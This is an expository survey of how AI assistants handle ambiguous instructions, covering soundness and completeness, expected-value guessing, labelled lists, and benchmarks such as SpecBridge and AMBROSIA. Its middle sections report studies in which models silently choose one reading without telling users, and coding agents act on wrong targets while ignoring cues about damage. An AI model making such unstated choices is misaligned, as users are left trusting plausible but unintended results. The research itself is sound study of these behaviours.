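# Soundness and completeness when one AI response must serve an ambiguous instruction

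## What soundness and completeness mean for an ambiguous instruction

An instruction is ambiguous when it has more than one possible meaning and the right response depends on which one the speaker intended. People often give each other ambiguous instructions and seldom notice, because shared circumstances usually make the meaning clear. An AI assistant built on a large language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) has fewer shared circumstances to go on, and sometimes has only the words. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, treat the intent behind a request as a hidden variable that many wordings can express. A traveller who wants the fastest way to Terminal B may ask for a shortcut, complain about the distance or mention a flight to catch, and the assistant should respond to all of these alike. An ambiguous instruction presents the reverse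 problem, because one wording can express several intents and the assistant has to respond without knowing which one the speaker has.

A *reading* of an instruction is one specific thing the user could have meant by it. The *reasonable readings* are those that a competent person would accept as possible given the same context. An *acceptable output* for a reading is one that would satisfy a user who meant it, and A(i) is the set of all acceptable outputs for reading i. This set can be large even when the instruction is unambiguous. For example, dozens of different suggestions would satisfy someone who asks how to organise a desk. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) built a detector of ambiguous questions that distinguishes having many good answers from having several meanings, because earlier detectors had treated widely varying candidate answers as a sign of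 ambiguity.

In an invented example, a sales manager types "Report last quarter's sales" on 20 August to an assistant that can see the company's accounts. She may mean the last full calendar quarter (April to June), the company's last fiscal quarter (May to July) or, speaking loosely, the last 90 days. Suppose that, given how people in her position talk, these readings have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the accounts show sales of $4.2 million, $4.5 million and $4.7 million respectively.

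The words could also have a fourth meaning, the final 25 per cent of the entries in the sales table, but no competent colleague would accept that reading, so it stays out of the set. If the manager had mentioned the fiscal report two messages earlier, the calendar quarter would probably drop out too. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe that context can add readings as well as remove them. In a collection of questions about financial documents, they found some that look underspecified but are clear given the earlier conversation, and others that look precise but are ambiguous because of a detail in the document.

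### When one output can serve every reading

An output serves reading i when it belongs to A(i), so one output can serve every reading exactly when the sets A(i) share a member. This condition is nearly trivial as logic, but it is useful because it shifts attention from the instruction's wording to what would satisfy the people who might have sent it. Instructions that look much alike can differ completely in what would satisfy those people.

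Lee and colleagues give the example "Where is the Colosseum?" One user wants the city and another wants the country. "Rome, Italy" satisfies both, so the sets overlap and the assistant has nothing to trade off. But for "What is the capital of Georgia?", the user who means the country needs Tbilisi and the user who means the American state needs Atlanta. Lee and colleagues gave their annotators a test that is close to the overlap condition. Two answers belong to the same interpretation if one response can include both without either becoming false, irrelevant or misleading. By that test, a film's several filming locations belong together, as do the peak, state and country where the oldest bristlecone pine stands.

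Sets also overlap when different readings have the same answer. If the manager's company began its fiscal year on 1 January, the calendar and fiscal quarters would be the same three months, and $4.2 million would be right for both. Lee and colleagues excluded such cases from their ambiguous questions because a system can answer them without finding out what the user meant.

Their test compares answers two at a time, but the general condition here is stricter. If the manager's instruction feeds a dashboard tile with room for two labelled figures, any two of her three readings can share a tile, but all three cannot. Every pair of sets A(i) then has a member in common, but the three together have none, so checking the readings pair by pair would wrongly suggest that one output can satisfy them all.

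For a case with no overlap at all, consider "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, take this request from *AMBROSIA* (2024), their own earlier benchmark of ambiguous questions put to databases. The assistant's job is to translate the request into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. If the budget applies to both genres, the condition in the query is

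(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20

and if it applies only to thrillers, the brackets go:

genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20

SQL applies AND before OR, so the second query returns every horror film at any price, plus the thrillers that cost 20 million. A single query either returns a horror film with a budget of 5 million or does not, and each choice is wrong for one of the two users. Saparina and Lapata remark that SQL may offer no natural way to write a unified response, for instance when the readings require tables of different shapes. One could add a column that marks which films meet which reading, but that is really a labelled list in table form, and a benchmark that compares the returned tables, as theirs does, would mark it wrong under both readings.

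The two queries conflict unless the database contains no horror film at any other budget, in which case they return identical results. Adding such a film would bring the conflict back, so the overlap condition depends on the database's contents as well as the instruction's wording.

### Set soundness, user soundness and completeness

The words "sound" and "complete" come from logic. A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true (in the sense of truth the system is about). Similarly, a response to an ambiguous instruction can be unsound because it contains something wrong, or incomplete because it leaves out something right. But what counts as right depends on how the instruction is read, so soundness can mean more than one thing here.

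An output has *set soundness* if every answer in it is right under at least one reasonable reading. It has *user soundness* if everything in it fits the reading that this particular user meant. It has *completeness* if it gives a right answer for every reasonable reading. The reply "$4.2 million" alone is set-sound but not complete, and it is user-sound if the manager meant April to June, which has probability 0.6. A reply of $4.3 million, caused by an arithmetic error, has none of these properties.

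An output can have both set soundness and completeness if it may hold several answers. For example, the assistant can give a figure for each of the three periods, and every line is correct. Completeness and user soundness conflict when two reasonable readings have no right answer in common. A complete output must contain a right answer to each, but whichever reading the user meant, the answer to the other does not fit, so the output is not user-sound. If the format allows only one answer, as with a single SQL query, no output can be complete for such readings.

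The labelled list of three figures is therefore set-sound and complete, even though two of the figures are not what this manager wanted. All three lines are true. "Fiscal quarter, May to July: $4.5 million" is just irrelevant to a manager who meant April to June. If she is at her desk and can pick out the right line in a second, the list satisfies her whichever reading she meant. It then belongs to A(i) for all three readings, so the sets share a member and the tradeoff disappears. If she pastes the reply into a slide without looking, or if a downstream script needs a single number, the list belongs to none of the sets.

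We can't tell these situations apart by logic alone, because whether a list belongs to A(i) depends on users and we have to observe them to find out. Saparina and Lapata lean towards the generous view. In the instructions for their human evaluation, they reason that a wrong answer is more useful with its interpretation attached, because the user can quickly recognise and reject it. That argument depends on the labels. "$4.2 million, $4.5 million, $4.7 million" contains the same right answers as the labelled version, but leaves the manager to guess which one is hers. Berant and colleagues mention that several answers are a burden on a small screen or when the assistant reads them aloud, which counts against even a labelled list.

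Completeness also has a limit, because it covers only the reasonable readings. A user may mean something that no competent person would gather from her words, such as when she writes "last quarter" but means the quarter before that. In that case, even a complete output doesn't give her an answer.

### Precision, recall and weighted coverage

Research on language models mostly speaks of precision, recall and coverage, which turn the yes-or-no properties into scores:

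- precision = answers in the output that are right under at least one reasonable reading ÷ all answers in the output
- recall = reasonable readings that receive a right answer ÷ all reasonable readings
- *weighted coverage* = the total probability of the readings that the output answers correctly

Precision is 1 exactly when a non-empty output is set-sound, and recall is 1 exactly when it is complete. Weighted coverage is also 1 for a complete output, but it gives an incomplete output more credit for covering a likely reading than an unlikely one. The table below shows the scores for the sales example. Its last column, which is not a standard score, gives the share of the answers that fits what this manager meant, averaged over the three things she might have meant.

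| Output | Precision | Recall | Weighted coverage | Average share that fits this user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarter only | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Calendar and fiscal quarter | 1 | 2/3 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| All three readings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All three, plus the last twelve months | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

Precision is 1 in the first three rows. On the standard scores, the full list ties with the single figure on precision and beats it on recall and weighted coverage. Its only disadvantage appears in the last column. For an output that gives right answers to k distinct readings and nothing else, the average share that fits the user is the total probability of those readings divided by k, which is their average probability. If the assistant adds readings in order of likelihood, each new one is no more probable than those already there, so this average can only fall or stay level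 while recall rises. This is the conflict between user soundness and completeness. The column doesn't show how much a lower share matters to the user, since a manager who finds her line at a glance loses almost nothing from a share of 1/3.

Published precision scores can differ from logical soundness when the output is empty. An empty output is logically sound because it contains no wrong answer, but the precision formula gives 0 ÷ 0. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of answers by precision and recall against a reference set. It gives an empty output a precision of 1 if the reference set is also empty and 0 otherwise, so an assistant can't score well by giving no answers when the reference set contains some.

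Tang and colleagues also use a series of increasingly strict pass-or-fail tests. A system passes the least strict test if the size of its answer set implies the right kind of action. Tang and colleagues found that a system can pass this test with the wrong answers in the set. For ambiguous questions, a stricter test requires at least two answers, all of them in the reference set, which is set soundness with a minimum size. The strictest test requires the exact reference set, which is set soundness and completeness together.

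Average recall doesn't show how often an output is complete. Saparina and Lapata therefore report full coverage, the percentage of questions for which the output contains every right answer. On ambiguous questions from *AMBROSIA*, their earlier system DisambigParse reached an average recall of 59.7 per cent but a full coverage of 30.5 per cent. On more than two thirds of the questions, the output missed the right answer for at least one legitimate reading. Saparina and Lapata also use precision and recall as training rewards.

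Weighted coverage requires the probability of each reading, which benchmarks seldom have. Berant and colleagues include a probability distribution over readings in their formal set-up but treat it as uniform in practice. Weighted coverage then equals recall, so the calendar figure would be 1/3 instead of 0.6, and a sensible guess would look little better than a random one. Experiments that assume a uniform distribution therefore understate how well guessing works when real users heavily favour one meaning.

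### Certain and possible answers

Database researchers have studied a closely related problem for decades, which is how to answer queries on tables with missing values. Imieliński and Lipski (1984) studied tables in which an entry may be a null, meaning that a value exists but is currently unknown, and wanted users to still get "perhaps partial, but correct" responses. The usual way to reason about such a table is to consider every way of filling its gaps, with each filled-in version called a possible world. *Efficient Approximation of Certain and Possible Answers for Ranking and Window Queries* (2023) defines certain answers as the rows that appear in the result in every possible world, and possible answers as the rows that appear in at least one. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) cites an earlier finding that SQL's handling of nulls is neither sound nor complete with respect to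 certain answers, meaning that SQL can return rows that are not certain and miss rows that are.

The same vocabulary applies to an ambiguous instruction if we replace worlds with readings. A possible answer is right under at least one reading, and set soundness means that everything in the output meets this condition. A certain answer is right under all readings. The logic is the same even though the source of uncertainty differs. The database researcher knows the question but lacks data, while the assistant has the data but is not quite sure what the question is.

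The parallel also shows that a response can be correct under every reading without being acceptable under every reading. In the film example, every film that the first query returns is also in the result of the second, so the certain answers are the horror films and thrillers that cost 20 million. An assistant that returns only those never shows anyone a wrong film, but a user who wanted all the horror films gets a table that may be missing most of them, with no sign that it is incomplete. Similarly, if the assistant tells the sales manager that sales were above $4 million, that is true under all three readings, but it is a partial answer, and she will still ask for the number. The test for overlap therefore has to look for a shared member of the sets A(i), because a statement that is true under every reading may not be in any of them.

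### Who decides which readings are reasonable

The discussion so far takes the set of reasonable readings as given. The definition depends on which readings a competent person would accept, so someone has to make that judgment. For *AMBROSIA*, 20 annotators did this, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They looked at a database and used templates to write ambiguous questions, along with the interpretations in plain language. For two kinds of ambiguity, this produced 863 questions with exactly two interpretations each. These readings are fairly certain because the annotators wrote the questions to have them. There is no such guarantee for requests from real users.

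For AmbigQA, a widely used benchmark from 2020, crowdworkers instead looked for the readings in questions that other people had written. Berant and colleagues found some of the annotated interpretations implausible, and kept only the questions on which a language model's judgement of ambiguity matched the human annotators'. Lee and colleagues checked 1,679 questions by hand. They relabelled 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 in the opposite direction, and added missing answers to 56. By subtraction, about 605 of the questions had originally been labelled ambiguous, so roughly a third of those lost the label. Some of these relabellings do not correct mistakes, because Lee and colleagues use a different definition, under which a question with compatible answers is not ambiguous.

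Tang and colleagues rebuilt a smaller set of 100 questions, 96 of them from AmbigQA, and their examples show errors in the original annotations. Annotators had split a two-part question about when and where the Winter Olympics began into two "readings". For a question about the latest version of the iPhone's software, they had given a version for each of several years, although "latest" has one answer at any given time. For other questions, they had missed a plausible reading or written several rewrites that led to the same answer.

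Such errors distort the scores in predictable ways. Suppose an annotator of the sales example overlooks the last 90 days. The reference set then has two members, so the precision of the thorough response, which lists all three figures, drops to 2/3 although nothing in it is wrong. Meanwhile, the recall of the narrow response, which gives only the calendar figure, rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Suppose instead that the annotator includes the absurd reading, the final 25 per cent of the entries in the table. The list of three then has a recall of only 3/4, and only a response that also includes the absurd reading gets perfect scores. A model trained or selected on such data would learn to add unnecessary readings to its responses.

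With the method that Tang and colleagues propose for recovering a model's answers, GPT-5.4-mini had a precision of about 51 per cent on their AmbigQA sample and about 82 per cent on the repaired set. Recall differed far less, at 71 and 75 per cent. Missing readings would produce this pattern. The two sets contain different questions, so annotation errors may not explain the whole gap, but Tang and colleagues think they probably explain much of it. They cannot guarantee that the repaired set is complete either.

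Handing the decision to a model doesn't solve the problem. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), by Su and Cardie, prompts a language model to judge whether a question is ambiguous, and describes an unambiguous question as one that "cannot be reasonably interpreted in multiple ways". The judgment depends on what "reasonably" means, which the model has to decide. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that the relaxed version of their definition of understanding a user's intent holds only relative to a chosen evaluator, who decides which prompts share an intent.

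Agreement between annotators cannot always settle which readings are reasonable. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* reports that two people who had written the labelling criteria themselves agreed on 88 per cent of the 150 questions they labelled independently. Some disagreement comes from vague guidelines and can be fixed with better instructions. But *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which studies the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, argues that some of it reflects legitimate differences in interpretation. If that is right, a reading that only one annotator in five defends may still be reasonable, and a majority vote would remove it even though completeness is meant to protect such readings. It is sensible to keep these readings but give them a low probability, so that leaving them out barely changes an output's weighted coverage.

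Completeness has no useful meaning for a fragment such as "what is the", which could start almost any question and so has no bounded list of readings. Lee and colleagues did not try to list the answers to such queries and treat them as needing clarification. When a question does have a bounded list, completeness as used here covers every reasonable reading, including those the model lacks the knowledge to answer. For example, Tang and colleagues ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that knows only the later film has no choice to make, and they argue that it should decide how to respond based on the answers it can give. That is reasonable advice for designing a model, but the response is still incomplete for a user who meant the 1967 film.

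When an instruction has several readings and no output serves them all, an assistant can guess, enumerate or ask, in the terms of Berant and colleagues. Guessing, or *committing*, means answering only one reading, with or without a note saying so. If the assistant doesn't tell the user that there was a choice, it has made a *silent choice*. Enumerating, or *listing*, means answering several readings in one response and labelling each answer with its reading. It becomes *over-hedging* when the assistant adds readings or qualifications whose burden on the user outweighs the chance that they help. Asking means putting a *clarifying question*, whose answer rules out some of the reasonable readings. A *response policy* is a rule that fixes what the assistant says for each instruction and each conversation so far. It has *policy completeness* if, for every reasonable reading, a user who meant that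 reading ends the conversation with a right answer within a stated number of turns.

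## Committing to the most probable reading

A colleague who hears "last quarter" usually picks the most likely meaning and answers. An assistant can do the same deliberately by estimating how probable each reading is, working out which answer has the highest expected value, and giving that answer.

### The expected-value rule for a single answer

Let p(i) be the probability that the user meant reading i, and let v(a, i) be the value to her of answer a if she did. The expected value of an answer is

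EV(a) = the sum, over all readings i, of p(i) × v(a, i)

and the assistant gives the answer for which this is highest. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the equivalent rule for classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into classes. A classifier should predict the class with the lowest expected cost, calculated from the probability of each class given the example. Here the readings take the place of the classes.

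Suppose first that every right answer is worth 1 and every wrong answer 0. EV(a) is then the answer's weighted coverage, which in the sales example is 0.6 for $4.2 million (calendar quarter), 0.3 for $4.5 million (fiscal quarter) and 0.1 for $4.7 million (last 90 days). The assistant should answer $4.2 million, which will be right 60 per cent of the time. The probability-weighted average of the three figures is $4.34 million, which is wrong under every reading. Picking each figure as often as its reading is probable gives a success rate of only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, and no random mixture of the three can exceed 0.6.

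Strictly, the rule picks the most probable answer, which may not come from the most probable reading if other readings share an answer. For example, the calendar quarter might have probability 0.4, and the fiscal quarter and the last 90 days 0.3 each. If the last two both came to $4.5 million, that figure would be right with probability 0.6, even though the calendar quarter was the most probable reading.

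The rate of 0.6 also assumes that the assistant calculates correctly. If it gets the calendar figure right nine times in ten, the success rate drops to 0.54. Better arithmetic can raise the rate to 0.6 but no higher, because the remaining failures come from not knowing which quarter the manager meant. A manager who always means the fiscal quarter gets the wrong figure every time, unless the assistant learns her habits.

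Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule appointments. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this with a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. A language model has no such separate step by default. *ConDABench* (2025), on data analysis, observes that one reading is usually slightly more likely given the prompt and the training data, and that the model consistently goes with it. The model has no built-in mechanism that measures the uncertainty and prompts it to ask the user a question. A reading with a probability of 0.34 can therefore produce the same confident answer as one with a probability of 0.95.

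### When one error costs more than another

Suppose that when people in the manager's position mean the fiscal quarter, they are filling in a report to the company's bank. A wrong figure there requires a formal correction, which counts as a loss of 10. Any other mistake wastes a minute of her time, which counts as a loss of 1.

| Answer | Cost if she meant calendar (0.6) | Cost if she meant fiscal (0.3) | Cost if she meant 90 days (0.1) | Expected cost |
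|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarter | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Fiscal quarter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Last 90 days | 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.6 |

The fiscal figure has by far the lowest expected loss, although it is right only half as often as the calendar figure. It becomes the better choice once the loss from the serious mistake exceeds 2, the ratio of the two probabilities (0.6 to 0.3).

The assistant also needs better probability estimates when some errors are worse than others. If all errors were equally bad, it would only need to know which answer is most likely to be right, and it would choose the calendar quarter whether it estimated that reading's probability at 0.6 or 0.9. With the costs in the table, the choice depends on the exact probabilities. If the fiscal quarter had a probability of 0.05 and the calendar quarter 0.85, the expected cost would be 0.95 for the fiscal figure and 0.6 for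 the calendar figure, so the assistant should go back to the calendar quarter.

Sometimes the assistant can avoid the more serious mistake by doing less. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an assistant told to "clear out" old files could archive them, which the user can undo, even if the user more likely meant deletion.

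Some evidence suggests that AI agents give too little weight to the stakes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five coding-agent configurations on 69 families of tasks in running and deploying software, modelled on real incidents. The experiment varied how clear the instruction's intent was, how precisely it identified its target and how much damage the action could do, while keeping the safe action the same. Unclear targets accounted for most of the actions on the wrong target. Cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect, although under the expected-value rule they should often have had a strong one.

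### Silent and declared choices

The reply "$4.2 million" is a silent choice. A declared choice gives the same figure and adds "I took this to mean the calendar quarter, April to June". Both are right 60 per cent of the time, but they differ in how easily the reader can spot the error in the other 40 per cent. A manager who meant the fiscal quarter can see from the declaration that the dates are wrong and correct them. The silent reply gives her only a sales figure that is also plausible for the fiscal quarter, so nothing prompts her to check it unless she already has a rough idea of the right number.

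The problem is worst when the user can't see how an answer was produced. In text-to-SQL, a model translates a request into a database query, and the user often reads only the result. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, point out that such users can see the error when a query fails, so the dangerous query is one that runs and returns a plausible number that isn't the one they meant. Users also tend to trust such numbers. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites an earlier finding that people who program as part of another job were far more likely to accept an incorrect computed value than to reject a correct one.

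One remedy is to show the user the query, but *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) notes that users struggle to find and repair errors in system-written SQL. The paper also describes an older proposal to translate the query back into ordinary language so that the user can confirm it. Stating the chosen reading is a shorter version of this, limited to the point on which the readings differ.

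Some replies state the reading without mentioning that there was a choice, such as "Sales for April to June were $4.2 million." These still count as silent by the definition used here. A careful manager could catch the mismatch, but the reply gives her no hint that the instruction was ambiguous.

When an assistant states which reading it chose, users can correct it, but many don't. In *Who's That Player?*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 16 people watch football clips in a virtual-reality headset and ask spoken questions. The system either answered by voice alone or also marked on the display the player, moment, zone or statistic it had assumed. The markings made it easier to identify which player the system meant (5.94 against 4.69 on a seven-point scale). On some trials, the researchers steered the system to a plausible but less likely reading. With the markings visible, participants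 corrected it in only 38 per cent of these trials, which wasn't a significant improvement on voice alone for any type of ambiguity. Having to put every correction into words may have discouraged participants, and the true rate may be higher because the researchers counted only explicit phrases such as "not that".

As a rough illustration, if 38 per cent of the managers who got the wrong figure corrected the assistant and then got the right one, the eventual success rate would rise from 0.6 to about 0.75.

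### How often current models report a choice

Xu and colleagues built a test called SpecBridge to measure unstated choices in how a model calculates a number. One example is a request for the "average rental price per day" of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2. But the average price divided by the average rental period is $6 ÷ 4 = $1.50. Both readings are reasonable, and all four models in the test returned the first. Two mentioned the choice, and one also gave the second answer.

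Such choices have changed published findings. Xu and colleagues cite an influential study of public debt that averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so one year of data from New Zealand counted as much as decades from another country. With corrected data and equal weight for every year, the average growth rate for high-debt countries changed from −0.1 to 2.2 per cent a year.

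Each SpecBridge test consists of three requests that differ only in one calculation choice. The first specifies reading A, the second specifies reading B, and the third leaves the choice open. Xu and colleagues ran every query the models returned and compared the results with those of reference queries, while a separate model judged whether the explanation mentioned the choice. Two authors reviewed 307 candidate sets of requests without seeing any model's results, and kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. They then dropped the types of choice that existing benchmarks almost always resolve the same way, which left 204 sets.

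The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The prompt made the test easier by asking them to state any important assumption that the request didn't settle and to supply queries for other readings. Even so, the models stated the assumption in only 38 to 70 per cent of all sets. Among the sets where a model answered both specific requests correctly, Sonnet returned both readings for the open request in 58 per cent, Sol in 48 per cent, Haiku in 31 per cent and Luna in 15 per cent.

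Xu and colleagues conclude that when the models miss a reading, they can usually compute it but fail to report it. In 72 to 94 per cent of the cases where a model missed a reading, the same model computed it correctly when a specific request asked for that reading alone. The wording was otherwise identical, so the difficulty of the calculation can't explain most of the misses. When a model did state its reading, the statement matched the query it wrote in at least 99 per cent of responses, so users can generally rely on these statements.

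A "failure to report" may mean that the model considered the second reading and left it out, or that it never considered it, and the test doesn't separate these cases. The results for ties suggest that models fairly often never consider the second reading. When several rows tied for a place at the cut-off, Sonnet returned both readings (one tied row, or all of them) in only one of 22 sets, compared with 68 per cent of the sets about how to average. A request for the ten largest items contains no word that draws attention to ties. The gains from Xu and colleagues' method, Decide-Then-Answer, indicate that models can often find the missing readings when told to look for them.

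Ability matters more on *AMBROSIA*, where the ambiguity lies in the wording of the question. There, the models could compute only 49 to 66 per cent of the readings they had missed. But even when a model answered every unambiguous version of a question correctly, it returned all the readings for the ambiguous version in 12 to 28 per cent of cases.

Asking the same model several times doesn't reliably produce the other reading. On 55 randomly chosen sets, no model gave both readings in more than 14 sets across five separate attempts without explanations, while a single response from Sonnet that followed the full prompt gave both in 34.

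It is also unclear whether models choose the reading users most probably mean. On 61 sets about ties and counting, 76 to 91 per cent of the models' main answers that matched either reading followed benchmark authors' usual convention. That convention also gives the simpler query, so the models may simply prefer simple queries. On a benchmark's own questions about ties and counting, the preference was reversed. We can't tell from either result how often the models would satisfy real analysts, because nobody measured what share of analysts intend each reading.

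### Why benchmarks reward guessing

Most text-to-SQL benchmarks pair each question with a single reference query and mark an answer correct if it returns the same result. On an ambiguous question, an answer's expected score is therefore the probability that the benchmark's author intended the reading it follows. The best strategy is to guess what the author meant. Stating which reading was chosen adds nothing to the score, and asking for clarification scores zero.

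The right guess depends on who wrote the question. In BIRD and Spider, two widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks, some questions ask for an extreme value that several rows tie for. The reference answers to BIRD's questions and to those written for Spider return one row over 90 per cent of the time. Spider also includes questions from two older collections, Geo and Restaurants, whose references return a single row for only 21 of 247 such questions. A model that has learned BIRD's convention would therefore get most of these wrong, even where the wording is the same.

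To measure how much this affects scores, Xu and colleagues took BIRD questions whose answers change with a different choice about ties, counting or joining tables. Two authors confirmed that the alternative reading was valid for 79 of them. Judged against BIRD's references, 25 per cent of the four models' answers were correct. Accepting either reading raised this to 57 per cent, because 99 of the 236 answers marked wrong were right under the other reading. The remaining 137 were wrong under both, so ambiguity explains much of the low score but not all of it. The questions were chosen because their answers depend on the reading, which is true of about one in ten questions in BIRD's development set.

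Some of the 79 references may be mistakes. One question asks how many patients diagnosed with a certain condition have a normal level of total protein. All four models answered 37, the number of patients, but BIRD's reference gives 780, the number of laboratory records. A doctor who asked about patients would be unlikely to accept 780. If no competent person would, the question has only one reasonable reading and BIRD's answer is wrong. The models still deserved credit, but such cases make the rise from 25 to 57 per cent an imperfect measure of ambiguity.

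### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

SpecBridge leaves open whether models notice an ambiguity that they don't mention. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie examined this using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which annotators had labelled ambiguous and 425 unambiguous. They asked ten models to answer each question and, separately, to judge whether it was ambiguous. Another model then classified the replies to the questions by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

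When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models recognised between 55 and 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, while GPT-4 recognised 15 per cent. When answering, the models asked clarifying questions on only 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of the ambiguous questions. The contrast was clearest for GPT-4o, which recognised 80 per cent of them but asked for clarification on 0.5 per cent. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages generally made clarifying questions even rarer.

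The recognition figures look less impressive next to the results for clear questions, 62 per cent of which GPT-4o also called ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called 70 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 68 per cent of the clear ones ambiguous, so its label barely distinguished the two. Without the Wikipedia passages, no model's two rates differed by more than 25 percentage points. A model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones, but it would be a nuisance if it acted on every such judgment. The models probably do detect some ambiguity that they don't mention, but less than the recognition figures suggest.

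The low rate of clarifying questions is limited evidence that the models chose a reading silently. The task was to answer directly, which discourages asking. The classification also had no category for a declared choice, so a reply that began "Assuming you mean the 1982 film" would count as an ordinary answer. The models (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5) are also several generations old. SpecBridge is better evidence about declared choices in current models, although its prompt asked models to declare their choices.

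Su and Cardie suggest that training produces the gap, because human raters prefer responses that look helpful, and a direct answer looks more helpful than an expression of doubt. *ConDABench* similarly suggests that standard training penalised models for not answering directly. Benchmarks with one reference answer would create the same incentive if developers used them to train or select models. These explanations are plausible, but neither *Knowing but Not Showing* nor SpecBridge tested them by training a model under different rewards.

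## Answering several readings in one response

The SpecBridge tests showed that models can usually compute the readings they leave out. An assistant can therefore give several answers together instead of choosing one. For the sales manager, this takes four steps:

1. Find the possible readings: the calendar quarter, the fiscal quarter, the last 90 days and the final 25 per cent of the table's entries.
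2. Drop the implausible ones, here the last.
3. Answer each of the others from the accounts.
4. Label each answer with its reading, as in "Calendar quarter, April to June: $4.2 million".

If the assistant misses a reading in the first step, the later steps can't recover it. If it keeps an implausible reading in the second step, the manager has an extra line to read past but can still find her figure.

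### From long answers to labelled ones

An early version of the format appears in NaLIR (2014), a system that let people query a database in ordinary language. Xu and colleagues describe how it settled easy ambiguities without comment. For each hard one, it explained its reading and offered others for the user to choose from.

Work on general questions at first took a different form. ASQA (2022) extended the AmbigQA benchmark by requiring one long answer that covers the different readings. Saparina and Lapata show what this looks like with a passage about Silesia, a region that several states have ruled. After asking when Bohemia ruled it, the user asks, "What other state ruled it?" A long answer says that Greater Moravia ruled in the ninth century, and later the Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire. A labelled list contains the same facts in three separate pairs:

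- the state before Bohemia: Greater Moravia
- the state after Bohemia: the early Polish state
- the ruler in the 14th century: the Holy Roman Empire

With the list, a user who wanted Bohemia's successor can find it without working out how the sentence relates to her question. A program can also separate the answers easily, which is hard with prose.

### Finding the readings a model can answer

An assistant can answer a reading only if it has the necessary knowledge. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish world ambiguity, the number of different correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a model can produce. For the question about the snake in *The Jungle Book*, world ambiguity is two, but model ambiguity is one for a model that knows only the 2016 film. On AmbigQA, larger models could produce more of the correct answers, but even the strongest produced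 far fewer than all of them on average.

Simply asking a model for every possible answer doesn't measure model ambiguity, because the model may also invent some. CircleClar, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, tests each candidate by going from the answer to a more specific question and back:

1. Ask the model six times to list all plausible answers, and merge those that mean the same.
2. For each candidate, have the model rewrite the question so that this candidate becomes the only right answer. For Scarlett Johansson, the rewrite might be "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film of *The Jungle Book*?"
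3. Put the rewritten question to the model ten times.
4. Keep the candidate if it is the most frequent answer and comes back at least six times.

The reasoning behind the test is that a real answer should have a question that leads to it. Tang and colleagues count a rewrite as valid only if it has exactly one answer and that answer is also a right answer to the original question. They treat rewrites with the same answer as equivalent. If every right answer has at least one valid rewrite, then right answers and groups of equivalent rewrites match one to one. The number of right answers then equals the number of readings, with readings that share an answer counted as one.

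The test helps most with smaller models. On the repaired AmbigQA questions, GPT-5.4-mini had a precision of about 60 per cent when asked once for all plausible answers, and CircleClar raised this to 82 per cent with almost no change in recall. For the larger GPT-5.5, precision rose only from 79 to 81 per cent. CircleClar had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in seven of twelve pairings of model and dataset.

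CircleClar can't recover a reading that the model doesn't generate in the first step. It also keeps a false answer if the model consistently treats it as true. And it doesn't rank the answers it keeps by how likely the user is to want them.

### Training a model to list

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open model with four billion parameters, to carry out all the steps in one response. Their method, IntentRL, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to each request, a formula scores each one, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A response can contain up to five readings. The model writes them in sequence, so each reading depends on the ones before it, which encourages variety.

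The training data gives the right answers to each request but doesn't spell out the readings. To score a response, a program compares each of its answers with each reference answer. In SQL tasks, a pair scores 1 if both queries return the same result and 0 otherwise. In text tasks, the score depends on how many words the two answers share. The program then matches answers to references one to one and chooses the matching with the highest total score. This prevents a single answer that names all of Silesia's rulers from earning credit for each of them. The reward is:

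- for an ambiguous request, the total score of the matched pairs ÷ the number of reference answers (recall)
- for a clear request, the total score of the matched pairs ÷ the number of answers in the response (precision)

Suppose a response to the sales manager gives $4.2 million, $4.5 million and an incorrect $5 million. It matches two of the three reference answers, so the reward is 2/3. The reward would be the same without the incorrect figure, so the model has no incentive to leave it out. Extra figures lower the reward only when the request is clear. If she had asked specifically for the calendar quarter, the same response would earn only 1/3.

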